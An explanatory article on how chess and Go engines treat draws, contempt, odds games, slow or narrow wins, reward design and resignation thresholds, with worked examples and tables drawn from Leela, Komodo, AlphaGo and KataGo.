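In the last round of a 2007 rapid championship for computers, HIARCS had to beat the engine Alaric to share first place with Rybka. When the game reached a blocked position, the HIARCS team raised contempt to one pawn. The team said this "obviously messed things up", as quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *WCRCC 2007*. The wiki's page on contempt cites the game as a warning against having a stronger program avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

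The team had a good reason to devalue the draw regardless of Alaric's strength. If only first place mattered, a draw was worth no more than a loss, as in the must-win game described earlier. But contempt makes an engine accept a worse position to avoid a draw, even when doing so doesn't improve its chances of winning. In a blocked position, for example, giving up a pawn to keep the game going may only make a loss more likely.

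An engine can make the same mistake without any contempt if it is too optimistic about its position. In a 2007 match in Mexico, Rybka had extra material but could not break through against another engine, Zappa. Doggers reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100 and Zappa's operator declined, although Zappa had no winning chances. He knew that Rybka rated its position above 0 and would therefore sacrifice a pawn to avoid a draw when the fifty-move limit approached. It did, and Zappa eventually won. Rybka's mistake came from overrating its position, since it valued the draw correctly.

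The opposite failure happened at the 1990 microcomputer championship in Lyon. Échec's programmers suspected a bug in their program and would have been happy with a draw against Mephisto, so they made a draw worth +4 pawns to Échec. Mephisto's programmer made a draw worth −2 pawns to his own program. Jean-Christophe Weill, one of Échec's programmers, recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Échec* that Mephisto took a poisoned pawn and got into a losing position. Échec then tried to repeat moves instead of winning. Mephisto avoided the repetition until it rated its own position below −2, and the game ended in a draw. Weill thinks a win would have given Échec the tournament.

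### Why contempt can raise the score

These games show how contempt goes wrong, but not whether it usually helps. In *The importance of contempt*, Don describes how his engine Komodo almost accepted a draw against a much weaker opponent at a tournament in Leiden because it rated its own position slightly below 0. He then tested five draw scores against a handicapped opponent about 270 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 83%. Komodo played more than 9,500 games with each score.

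| Draw score (pawns) | Komodo's score | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 19.9% |
| −0.1 | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| −0.2 | 85.2% | 17.1% |
| −0.3 | 85.5% | 16.1% |
| −0.4 | 84.7% | 16.5% |

Komodo's share of draws fell by 3.8 percentage points between 0 and −0.3. Wins rose by about 3.7 points and losses by only 0.1, so nearly all the avoided draws became wins. The drop in rating at −0.4 may be chance, since each rating had a margin of error of about 9 Elo points.

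Every draw in this test still counted as half a point. If Komodo's evaluations of positions had been accurate, treating a draw as worth less could only have lowered its score. The lower draw score helped because Komodo evaluated positions as if its weaker opponent played as well as it did, and so underestimated what it would gain by playing on. Against an equal opponent, Komodo did not make this error, and a draw score of −0.1 lowered its rating by 5 Elo points or more.

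Komodo's setting affected only draws that the search actually reached, such as repetitions and stalemates. It did nothing to stop the engine from drifting into a dull position that would be drawn forty moves later. In the same discussion, a developer of the engine Hannibal posted a formula that deals with this. Hannibal estimates how drawish a position is, as a fraction k, and uses

rating × (1 − k) + draw score × k.

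With a draw score of −0.3, a position rated +0.5 with k = 0.8 scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.14, so the engine chooses a position with a lower rating that is less likely to end in a draw. The programmer has to write the rules for k by hand.

### Half a win

AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the results of games, and its network predicted the result as a single number. Early versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method, did the same. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that this approach began with Go, where draws are so rare that one number can serve as the probability of winning. To fit chess into the same format, both programs counted a draw as half a win, so the number is the expected score. An expected score of 0.5 can mean a certain draw or a 50% chance each of winning and losing.

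Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. This *win/draw/loss estimate* differed between two drawn games that Leela played against Stockfish in the final of an engine championship. In game 53, Stockfish rated every position from move 22 onwards at exactly 0, but Leela gave a draw a probability below 50% until about move 50, with good winning chances for both sides. In game 71, Leela gave a draw a high probability almost from the start.

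A sample output in Leela Chess Zero's description shows a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing. The table compares these chances with those for an invented quiet position that has the same expected score.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Value at δ = ½ | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (Leela's sample) | 39.5% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 0.557 | 0.395 | 0.719 |
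| Quiet (invented) | 15.7% | 80.0% | 4.3% | 0.557 | 0.157 | 0.957 |

At δ = ½ the positions are equally good. A player who must win should choose the sharp one, which offers two and a half times the chance of winning, and a player who needs only a draw should choose the quiet one. An engine that stores only the expected score of 0.557 can't distinguish between them. That score is compatible with any chance of winning from 11.4%, if the engine never loses, to 55.7%, if it never draws.

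### A draw score for Leela

With three separate probabilities, Leela could weigh draws differently without new training. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes the developers' attempts to do this. In March 2020 they added a draw-score setting, which lets the search seek or avoid draws by changing δ. They also wanted to support *Armageddon*, a tiebreak format in which a draw counts as a win for Black, usually in exchange for less thinking time. The draw value is then 0 for White and 1 for Black. *centipawn score taking armageddon into account*, by another engine's developer, does the same calculation by adding the probability of a draw to Black's probability of winning.

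The Leela developers made a training run, T71.5, that consisted only of Armageddon games, but the results disappointed them. The draw score had little effect on which openings Leela chose, and its Armageddon play suffered because White has little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the normal starting position.

Suppose White wins 3% of games after one opening move and 2% after another. At δ = 0, the one that wins 3% is better by 0.01, a difference that errors in the estimates can easily hide. In training, Black would succeed in nearly every game, so the network would have few differences in results to learn from. The same imbalance affects competitions. ChessBase's *Komodo and Ginkgo are 2022 world champions* describes an engine championship that was decided by an Armageddon game after two drawn playoff games. Ginkgo won the toss, chose Black, and took the title with a draw.

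### Changing the estimates instead

In 2023 Leela's developers added a form of contempt that doesn't change the value of a draw. The user enters a playing strength and the rating difference between the two players. Leela adjusts its win/draw/loss estimates to match, since less accurate players draw less often and a stronger player wins more of the decisive games. The search then uses the adjusted estimates to choose moves. The setting doesn't change Leela's skill, so the search still finds tactics that players of the stated strength would miss.

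This leads an engine to take different risks than a draw score does. In a made-up example, an engine in a slightly worse position has three choices. It can repeat moves for a certain draw, play on quietly, or sacrifice a piece for an attack that even a weaker opponent would defend against correctly if a defense exists. Against an equal opponent, quiet play wins 10% of the time, draws 70% and loses 20%. Against a weaker opponent, it wins 35% of the time, draws 55% and loses 10%. The attack wins 40% of the time against either opponent and otherwise loses.

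| Choice | Equal opponent, δ = ½ | Equal opponent, δ = 0.2 | Weaker opponent, δ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat moves | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Play on quietly | 0.45 | 0.24 | **0.625** |
| Attack | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.40 |

Lowering δ makes the engine attack, although this reduces its expected score under the normal rules from 0.50 to 0.40. Attacking is the right choice if a draw is nearly worthless, as it was for HIARCS in 2007. Changing the forecast makes the engine play on quietly, which raises its expected score under the normal rules if the opponent is in fact weaker. Komodo's contempt setting would also have led to quiet play here, because it lowered the score of the repetition and didn't change the scores of the other two choices.

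For a game that White must win, Leela's developers recommend both entering the real rating difference and setting the draw score to −1, which makes a draw as bad as a loss.

An engine takes the wrong risks when its forecast is wrong, and the first version of this contempt was badly calibrated. According to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), a user who wanted to simulate a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300 had to enter 2750 and 2550, because entering the true ratings made the gap far too large. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler had entered 2700 and 2300 for a series of videos on openings, with contempt at half strength. On the corrected scale, this was roughly a 2300 player against a 1950 player, so Leela recommended wilder openings than he probably intended.

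### Playing without a knight

The forecast matters most in games at *odds*, in which the stronger side starts without a piece. A side that is a knight down against an equally good opponent should lose whatever it plays, so an engine that expects perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves. It needs positions in which the opponent can go wrong, and equal trades usually make those harder to reach. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who tunes and runs Leela's odds bots, says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

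Traditional engines struggled when giving knight odds. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches from 2020 to 2022 in which grandmasters who received a knight from Komodo or its successor all won, by scores between 4–2 and 5–1. Leela's first knight-odds bot used an ordinary network with contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a configuration with a draw score of 0, meaning normal chess scoring, and a contempt of 450 Elo points, so all of the adjustment was in the forecast.

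David Navara beat this kind of bot 7–3 in March 2024. According to *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), he had played through more than 250 of its games and settled on simple principles, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions quiet. In other games, the bot sometimes chose to exchange pieces when this left its opponent's remaining pieces passive, so avoiding simplification is only a rule of thumb for the bot.

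The developers then trained networks for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, explains that the training games paired the contempt version of Leela, a knight down, with an engine that imitated strong human players. The network learned from these games how such opponents go wrong, and no longer relied only on a rating difference entered by hand. Leela's results improved sharply. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares Navara's match with one against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical. In games with three minutes per player and two seconds added per move, Navara had won four, drawn one and lost one, while Liang won none, drew four and lost six.

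| Opponent | Date | Missing from Leela's side | Speed | Leela–opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Blitz | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Fast games | 9½–4½ |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 3½–4½ |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 8½–½ |
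| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | Rook | Blitz | 9½–4½ |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

The speed of play affects these scores as much as the handicap does, because a person with more time makes fewer of the mistakes the bot depends on. Benjamin, a former US champion with a much lower rating than Caruana, won his match with an hour per game. Kaufman, quoted in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, reported two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws, and described the engine as lucky to draw the last of these.

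### Draws that the odds bot gave away

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up a queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 or so games, and that Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played over 400 more games before Xiong won the prize. Participants noticed that draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed a repetition when it was still far behind. Draws were little help, since a player who drew every game would finish level and win nothing.

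For an engine that counts a draw as half a win, allowing a draw by repetition makes sense whenever it expects to score less than half a point by playing on. But that expectation can be wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* explains that the bots play as if their opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. Suppose the opening goes well for the human and Leela's estimate of its own score falls to 0.4, so it accepts a draw worth 0.5. If the human is much weaker than Leela assumes, and Leela would have scored 0.7 on average by playing on, it gives up 0.2 points by drawing.

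The Jerusalem results fit this explanation. Playing without a rook at slow time controls, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating, which takes the strength of the opponents into account, was 2321 overall but 2417 against titled players. Weaker players accepted early draws by repetition, while stronger ones played on and often lost. With only 17 games against titled players, the difference could partly be luck, though the developers say they regularly see the same pattern.

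A lower draw value would have stopped some of these repetitions, but it would also have made Leela take bad risks against players who deserved their draws. The developers have mostly worked on the forecast instead. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), Kaufman expected a network trained for rook odds to concede draws far less readily than the one it replaced. A network that has often won without a rook probably rates fewer such positions as hopeless.

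### Search-contempt

Even with better networks, an ordinary Leela search plays well when giving odds only up to a point, then gets worse as it examines more positions. The search tries moves for both sides and spends more and more of its time on the replies that turn out best for the side making them. A longer search therefore evaluates moves as if against a stronger opponent. It finds the refutation of every trap, so it gives traps low scores and stops choosing them.

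*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the engine searches the opponent's replies but not how it chooses its own moves. At each position where the opponent is to move, the engine searches normally for a fixed number of visits, N, then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. After that, it picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

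For example, suppose N is 10, and six of the first ten visits go to the opponent's natural capture and four to a quiet retreat. A deeper search finds that the capture loses at once, giving the engine a score of 1, while the retreat gives it only 0.2. An ordinary search would shift almost entirely to the retreat and value the position at about 0.2. Search-contempt keeps the 60–40 split and values the position at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so it sets the trap. If N is infinite, the method is identical to ordinary search.

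Joshi compared the two methods against a fixed opponent, with Leela playing without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, games won | Search-contempt, games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

This comparison is better evidence than the matches against grandmasters, because only the search differs within each row and the value of a draw stays the same. It supports Joshi's explanation that a deep ordinary search overestimates the opponent. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo points for the odds bots against people online.

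The frozen replies can make the engine overestimate its chances. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread begun by Kaufman, one developer explains that a low limit caused blunders because the search relied on replies that no sensible opponent would choose. The newer bots divide their effort between frozen replies and an ordinary search that catches most of these blunders. He adds that the search still eventually refutes its own tricks and discards them.

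### More decisive games for training

The same method can reduce the number of draws in self-play. Joshi argues that training works best with roughly as many decisive games as draws. Good engines playing each other draw much more often than that. One set of 100 games with an ordinary search had about twenty draws for every decisive game.

AlphaZero's solution was to choose some moves partly at random, which produces more wins and losses by adding mistakes. With search-contempt, each side instead underestimates the other. With N set to 5, Joshi counted 1.38 decisive games for every draw. He then adjusted the random method to match that ratio and played the two versions against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of about 70 Elo points. With only 100 games, the margin of error puts the lead between roughly 20 and 120 points, but the result suggests that search-contempt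 produces decisive games while lowering the quality of play less.

In one of Joshi's training games, search-contempt pushed a pawn in a level position because the network rated the result as slightly good for White. A full search rated it at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1, close to a certain loss. Against a strong opponent this would be a blunder, but in training it takes the network into a position that it evaluates wrongly, so that it can learn the right value. Joshi expects this to make training far cheaper than AlphaZero's, but he tested only the games and did not train a new network on them.

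### Changing the rules of chess

Another way to reduce draws is to change the rules of chess, and so which positions are drawn, rather than how an engine treats draws. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess and compared its games with those under the normal rules. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world champion, judged the quality of the play. A draw counted as half a win in every version.

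Stalemate occurs when a player who is not in check has no legal move. It is a draw under the normal rules, but in one version it was a win for the side that caused it. This change has a precedent in shatranj, an ancestor of chess, where stalemate was also a win. It raises the value of stalemate from ½ to 1 for the player who causes it and lowers it from ½ to 0 for the other, while other draws keep their value.

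This version was among the four with the fewest draws, but the effect was small. Kramnik found that it hardly changed the opening or the middlegame, and that a defender could almost always hold a draw without needing stalemate. With a minute per move, White's average score rose only from 50.8% to 51.1%. Stalemates made up 37.2% of the decisive games, but that figure exaggerates their importance, since AlphaZero earned the same reward for stalemate as for checkmate and often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated.

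Changes to how the pieces move had more effect. In "Torpedo" chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere, which makes them much harder to stop. This version had among the fewest draws, and White scored 54.0% with a minute per move. Removing castling also reduced draws by leaving the kings exposed. In the first tournament where people played without castling, in Chennai in 2020, 89% of games had a winner, though the players had little experience of defending without it. AlphaZero drew more often in every version when it had a minute per move instead of a second, so some of the extra wins under new rules may disappear as players improve.

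## Won games that are not finished or pressed, in chess and Go

A program can value draws correctly and still have no reason to prefer one win to another, because a reward based only on the result is the same for every win. Programs trained this way may make aimless moves in won chess endgames or give away most of a large lead in Go.

### Shuffling in won endgames

Users of the chess engine Leela say it is *shuffling*, or "trolling", when it moves its pieces about in a won position without getting closer to mate. A king and queen can force mate against a bare king in ten moves or fewer, but an engine that values all wins equally can first move the queen back and forth for thirty moves, because every position along the way is still won. Traditional engines mostly avoid this because their programmers score a mate in three slightly higher than a mate in four.

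The fifty-move rule limits the delay. Shuffling is harmless as long as the engine makes a capture or a pawn move in time, since either one restarts the count. But if the winning side needs 15 accurate moves to force the next capture and only 12 remain before the limit, the game is now a draw, although the position would be won with a fresh count. As with the slack king moves described earlier, the reward already discourages losing a win this way, so the search or the learning is at fault.

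It is hard to say how often Leela lost wins this way. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared its moves with tablebases, databases of completely solved endgames. They tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces in which a wrong move was possible. Leela, using its stronger network and 400 simulations per move, spoiled the result in 714 of them, about one in 29,000. But they counted as correct any move that kept the result, so an engine that moved its queen back and forth forever could have had a perfect record. They left open how often such delays would run into the fifty-move rule.

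Other evidence is anecdotal. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a forum thread started by a user called 123, one participant said that Leela sometimes reached a won position against Stockfish, made a weak move near the end and drew. The participant added that training on such a game teaches the network that the won position was level. A weak move isn't necessarily a slow one, though, and the participant gave no figures.

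Draws under the fifty-move rule can also be misleading. In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang drew three one-minute games against Leela under the rule. According to *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, by Lichess, the chess website that hosted the match, all three involved fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the stronger side can't break. Leela had no way to agree to a draw, so it played on until the rule ended each game.

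The reward may not be the only cause of shuffling. A participant in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* recalled that a version of Komodo also shuffled in endgames when it used Monte Carlo tree search, as Leela does. Komodo's developers reportedly attributed this to the combination of the search and tablebases. Monte Carlo tree search rates a move by averaging over many continuations. When nearly all of them win, the averages are all close to the maximum, so the search has little basis for choosing the quickest win.

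### Predicting how many moves are left

In *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020), Leela's developers announced the *moves-left head*, a new network output that predicts how many half-moves (moves by one player) remain in the game. They hoped the search could use this prediction to take shorter routes to a win. They also considered using it in training games, so that later networks would learn to shuffle less even without it.

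Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the search uses the prediction. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When it is winning, it gives a small bonus to moves that should shorten the game and a small penalty to moves that should lengthen it. When it is losing, it does the reverse. The adjustment grows with the number of half-moves saved or added, up to a default cap of 0.03. Leela Chess Zero's published tournament settings use 0.0027 per half-move, so with the default cap the adjustment stops growing after about 11 half-moves.

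Suppose Leela rates one move at 0.98 but predicts it will lengthen the game by 15 half-moves, and rates another at 0.96 but predicts it will shorten the game by 15. Both adjustments are close to the cap, so the adjusted ratings are about 0.95 and 0.99, and Leela chooses the quicker win. If the quicker move were rated only 0.90, its adjusted rating would be about 0.93 and Leela would choose the slower one. The adjustments can change the gap between two moves by at most 0.06, which equals 3 percentage points of expected score.

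By default, Leela considers game length only when it rates a position above 0.8 or below −0.8. A rating of 0.8 corresponds to an expected score of 90%. The threshold matters because the network predicts when the game will end, regardless of the result. In a position rated 0.4, the shortest continuation may be to exchange pieces and draw quickly, so a bonus for finishing sooner could make Leela give up chances to win. Above 0.8, a shorter game is more likely to mean a faster win.

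Leela's early test settings gave game length much more influence than the later ones did. In April 2020 Karlson Pfannschmidt, who was working on the project, posted a threshold of 0.3 and a cap of 0.9 in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*. Each half-move counted for 0.009, so 15 half-moves came to 0.135 before further scaling, more than four times the later cap. He expected these settings to greatly reduce shuffling. But a participant in a 2021 discussion of the Go program KataGo wrote that the Leela project lacked experiments that could show whether the new output had helped.

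### Counting moves to the next capture

Tablebases can remove the guesswork from endgames with few pieces, but their makers still have to decide how to measure progress. One measure is the *distance to mate*, the number of moves to checkmate when the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. The Syzygy tablebases, which many engines use, instead store the distance to the next move that restarts the fifty-move count. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that these tablebases give the quickest route to a winning capture, winning pawn move or mate, not necessarily the fastest mate.

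The fifty-move rule explains this choice. The shortest route to mate may include more than fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, and then the defender can claim a draw. A player who always heads for the next capture or pawn move, which restarts the count, can avoid this draw whenever a win is possible within the rule.

The resulting moves can look absurd. Suppose White has a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn and can force mate in three without capturing anything. White can also take the pawn with the queen and let the black king recapture, leaving a king and rook against a bare king. White can still force a win from there, but mate may take up to 16 more moves. This measure favours giving up the queen because the next restart is one half-move away with the sacrifice and five away with the mate in three.

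Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* warns that choosing moves by Syzygy distance can produce very unnatural play. It suggests letting the engine search freely among the winning moves and using the distance only when the engine isn't making enough progress. Leela has a setting, off by default, that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest distance. Unlike a learned prediction of game length, the Syzygy distance guarantees that the engine makes progress, although it may greatly lengthen the game.

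### Small margins and strange moves in Go

In Go, the player who moves second receives compensation points called *komi*, typically 7.5, and the half point rules out draws. DeepMind explained that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The narrow result didn't mean that AlphaGo had been close to losing.

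A simple model shows why a program might give up points when it is ahead. Suppose that, for each possible move, the final margin follows a bell curve around an expected value.

| Position | Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Quiet | +6 | 3 | 97.7% |
| Ahead | Ambitious | +15 | 10 | 93.3% |
| Behind | Quiet | −6 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Behind | Wild | −15 | 10 | 6.7% |

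When the program is ahead, the quiet move gives up nine points on average but raises its chance of winning by more than four percentage points. When it is behind, the wild move also gives up nine points but nearly triples its chance of winning. The same reward therefore leads to small wins when the program is ahead and reckless play when it is behind.

The fourth game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known example of AlphaGo playing strangely when behind. Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the centre of the board, turned the game in his favour. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then made several moves that lost points for no visible gain, and later resigned.

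A reward that ignores margin can help explain those later moves. If every sound move almost certainly loses, a crude threat that works only when the opponent overlooks it may have the highest estimated chance of winning. A strong player will answer the threat, so the estimate is wrong, but losing by a few more points does not reduce the program's reward. The reward does not explain the error at move 79, where AlphaGo misjudged the position while still playing to keep its estimated lead.

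### Changing the compensation during the search

Go programmers had dealt with slack play before AlphaGo. Programs of the time rated a move by playing many quick, partly random games from the resulting position and counting the wins. In a handicap game, where the weaker player starts with extra stones, nearly all of these games might have the same winner. The win counts for different moves then hardly differed, so the program had little basis for choosing a move.

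Petr Baudiš proposed a remedy in *Balancing MCTS by Dynamically Adjusting the Komi Value* (2011). The program changes the komi inside its search to make the contest closer, while the real game keeps its normal komi. A program that is ahead has to win its simulated games by more points, and one that is behind can lose them by a few points and still count them as wins.

Suppose the leading program in the model above gives its opponent five extra points in the search. The quiet move then wins 63% of the imagined games and the ambitious one 84%, so the program chooses the ambitious move. Its real chance of winning falls from 97.7% to 93.3%. If the program is behind and gives itself five points, it plays the quiet move and gives up the ambitious move's better real chance of 6.7%.

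The adjustment can still help if the estimates in the table are wrong. When a program wins hundreds of simulated games by wide margins, it may not detect that a move slowly wastes its lead. A stronger player who has given a handicap may also do better to play solidly and wait for mistakes, but the search assumes the opponent is equally strong. The adjustment then corrects the forecast, much as some forms of contempt do in chess.

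Schmidt and colleagues mention a later version of the idea in the Go program SAI, which gives the losing side artificial bonus points so that the winner has to increase the real margin.

### KataGo's bonus for points

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put the margin into the objective itself. His program, KataGo, learns by self-play like AlphaZero, but its search maximises the sum of two terms:

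u = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c f((x − x₀)/b), where f(z) = (2/π) arctan z.

Here x is the final margin, negative for a loss, and b is the width of the board, which is 19 at standard size. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the margin. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. Because f always lies between −1 and 1, the bonus lies between −c and c, so at these weights any win scores higher than any loss.

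The curve is steepest at the expected margin. With c at 0.4, one extra point there adds about 0.013, equivalent to about two-thirds of a percentage point of winning chance. At 60 points above the expected margin, an extra point adds about an eleventh as much. Wu chose this shape to reward simple, likely gains without encouraging the program to chase huge but improbable ones. Since x₀ moves with the position, a program that is far ahead still has a reason to collect more points.

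Suppose KataGo expects to win by 1.5 points on a standard board. A safe move wins by exactly that margin. An ambitious move wins by 20.5 points with probability p and otherwise loses by 17.5. These two margins are 19 points above and below the expected one, so f is ½ after the win and −½ after the loss. The safe move is worth 1. The ambitious move is worth

(2p − 1) + c[½p − ½(1 − p)] = (2p − 1)(1 + c/2).

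If p is 95%, this equals 0.9(1 + c/2), which is greater than 1 when c is above 2/9, or about 0.22. At a weight of 0.1, KataGo would play the safe move. At 0.4, it would accept a 5% risk of losing, or any risk up to 8.3%, to win by 19 more points.

That is a large risk for a bonus meant to be secondary, although the example exaggerates it. KataGo averages the bonus over the range of margins it predicts for each position. This flattens the curve near the expected margin, so extra points usually add less to the bonus than they do in the example.

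Wu added the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. He did not report a test of the bonus by itself, but he did test a related change, in which the network learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without those predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. But a program could make these predictions to learn faster without being rewarded for the score, and still choose its moves only by their chance of winning.

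In *KataGo*, the post that began the 2021 discussion mentioned above, Smith (2021) claimed, without giving measurements, that KataGo does not suffer from slack play. Smith suggested a similar reward for chess, which would be larger for wins with more material left. Another participant objected that a Go player wins by having more territory, whereas a chess player can have more material and still lose. A material bonus might therefore do more harm in chess than a score bonus does in Go. The participant thought a bonus for quicker wins might be useful, as long as it didn't reduce the chance of winning.

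### Rewards based on rank

KataGo's bonus requires someone to choose a weight and a curve. Schmidt and colleagues instead reward a game by the share of recent training games that turned out worse, which requires only a ranking of outcomes. In Go, that ranking could put large wins above small ones and all wins above all losses.

Another way to understand this reward is to imagine pairing a game with every other recent game to form two-game matches in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games wins the match, and if each player wins one, the better win breaks the tie. The reward is the player's average score over all these matches. A trainer who thinks tiebreaks should matter less can award only α points for them, where α is less than 1, and at α = 0 the margin no longer matters.

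To compare this with KataGo's bonus for the same two Go moves, suppose half of recent games were wins, and that winning by 20.5 beats 90% of recent outcomes, winning by 1.5 beats 55%, and losing by 17.5 beats 10%. The ambitious move is then worth 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) and the safe one 0.55, so the program should choose the ambitious move whenever p is above 56.3%.

| Reward | Chance of winning needed for the ambitious move |
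|---|---|
| Result only | Never better than the safe move |
| KataGo's formula, c = 0.1 | 97.6% |
| KataGo's formula, c = 0.4 | 91.7% |
| KataGo's formula, c = 0.5 | 90.0% |
| Rank, α = ½ | 73.1% |
| Rank, α = 1 | 56.3% |

In this example, the method that avoids choosing a weight takes by far the largest risks. The threshold depends on the set of recent games, so the trainer has left the decision to the training data. Reducing α increases the bonus for outright wins and makes the program more careful.

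Schmidt and colleagues tested the method only on the small game with two chess kings, where the aim was to win quickly. Their network predicts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and the number of moves remaining if the game is won or lost. The move prediction resembles Leela's moves-left output, but separates quick wins from quick losses. After every 25 training games, the agent played 18 games against a perfect opponent.

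Agents with a hand-tuned reward for speed soon learned to play perfectly. The agent with the rank reward started more slowly, because it had no earlier games to compare with, but then learned quickly. Agents rewarded only for the result improved more slowly and never reached a perfect score. That score also counted how fast they won and how long they held out in lost positions, neither of which affected their reward.

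An agent with α = ½ learned faster at first than the one without the adjustment, then stopped improving for a while. It kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed the end, until the game timed out as a draw. Its reward already favoured quick wins, so a reward for speed doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to finish.

### Whether a slow or narrow win is a fault

Some of Leela's users did not think its endgames were a problem. In the 2020 discussion started by 123, one participant wrote that the results were quite good and the games were "just ugly". Another responded to complaints about sacrificed pieces by saying that ratings depend on results, not material. They also recalled that an earlier attempt to make Leela's endgames look better had made it less effective.

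This defence is convincing for a program that only has to win. It is weaker when the program misjudges which positions are won, because a program that keeps only a half-point lead in Go, or lets the fifty-move count run high in chess, has less room for mistakes. If its estimates included the chance of such mistakes, maximising the probability of winning would leave the right margin for error. The timeouts in the king game show that agents can learn estimates that omit this chance.

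A program that doesn't press its advantage is also less helpful to people who use it to study. A Go player who follows its advice to give up ten points may end up with a half-point lead that only the program could hold. A chess player who wants to know how to win an endgame learns little from forty moves of shuffling. For these users, a program that presses its advantage can be more useful even if it wins slightly less often, and Wu designed KataGo's bonus partly for them.

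## Resigning and passing in Go

A Go player who is sure of the result does not have to play to the end. Resigning gives the opponent the win at once. Passing gives up a turn, and after two passes in a row the game ends and the players or a computer count the points. A program that resigns or passes early relies on its own estimate of who is winning, so a wrong estimate can give the win to the wrong side.

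### Why programs resign

When only the result counts, resigning never raises a player's expected reward, because it guarantees a loss while playing on might still lead to a win. Programs resign during training to save computing time, which the reward doesn't measure.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the 2017 program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It chose each move with a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. If resigning cuts 100 moves from each of 20,000 games, the program avoids two million searches, or about 220 hours of computing.

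AlphaGo Zero rated positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and resigned when the rating fell below a threshold. A threshold of −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning, saves a lot of time but makes a program resign some games that it would have won. Lowering the threshold to −0.98, or a 1% chance, makes that mistake rare, but the program then plays many more hopeless moves.

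### How often a resignation is wrong

AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold adjusted automatically to keep *false positives*, games the program could have won if it had not resigned, below 5%. To count them, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of the self-play games and played those games to the end.

In each of these check games, one can note the first time that either player's rating falls below the threshold. That player would have resigned. If the same player goes on to win, the resignation would have been wrong. The rate of wrong resignations is then

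(check games won by the player who would have resigned) / (check games in which a player would have resigned).

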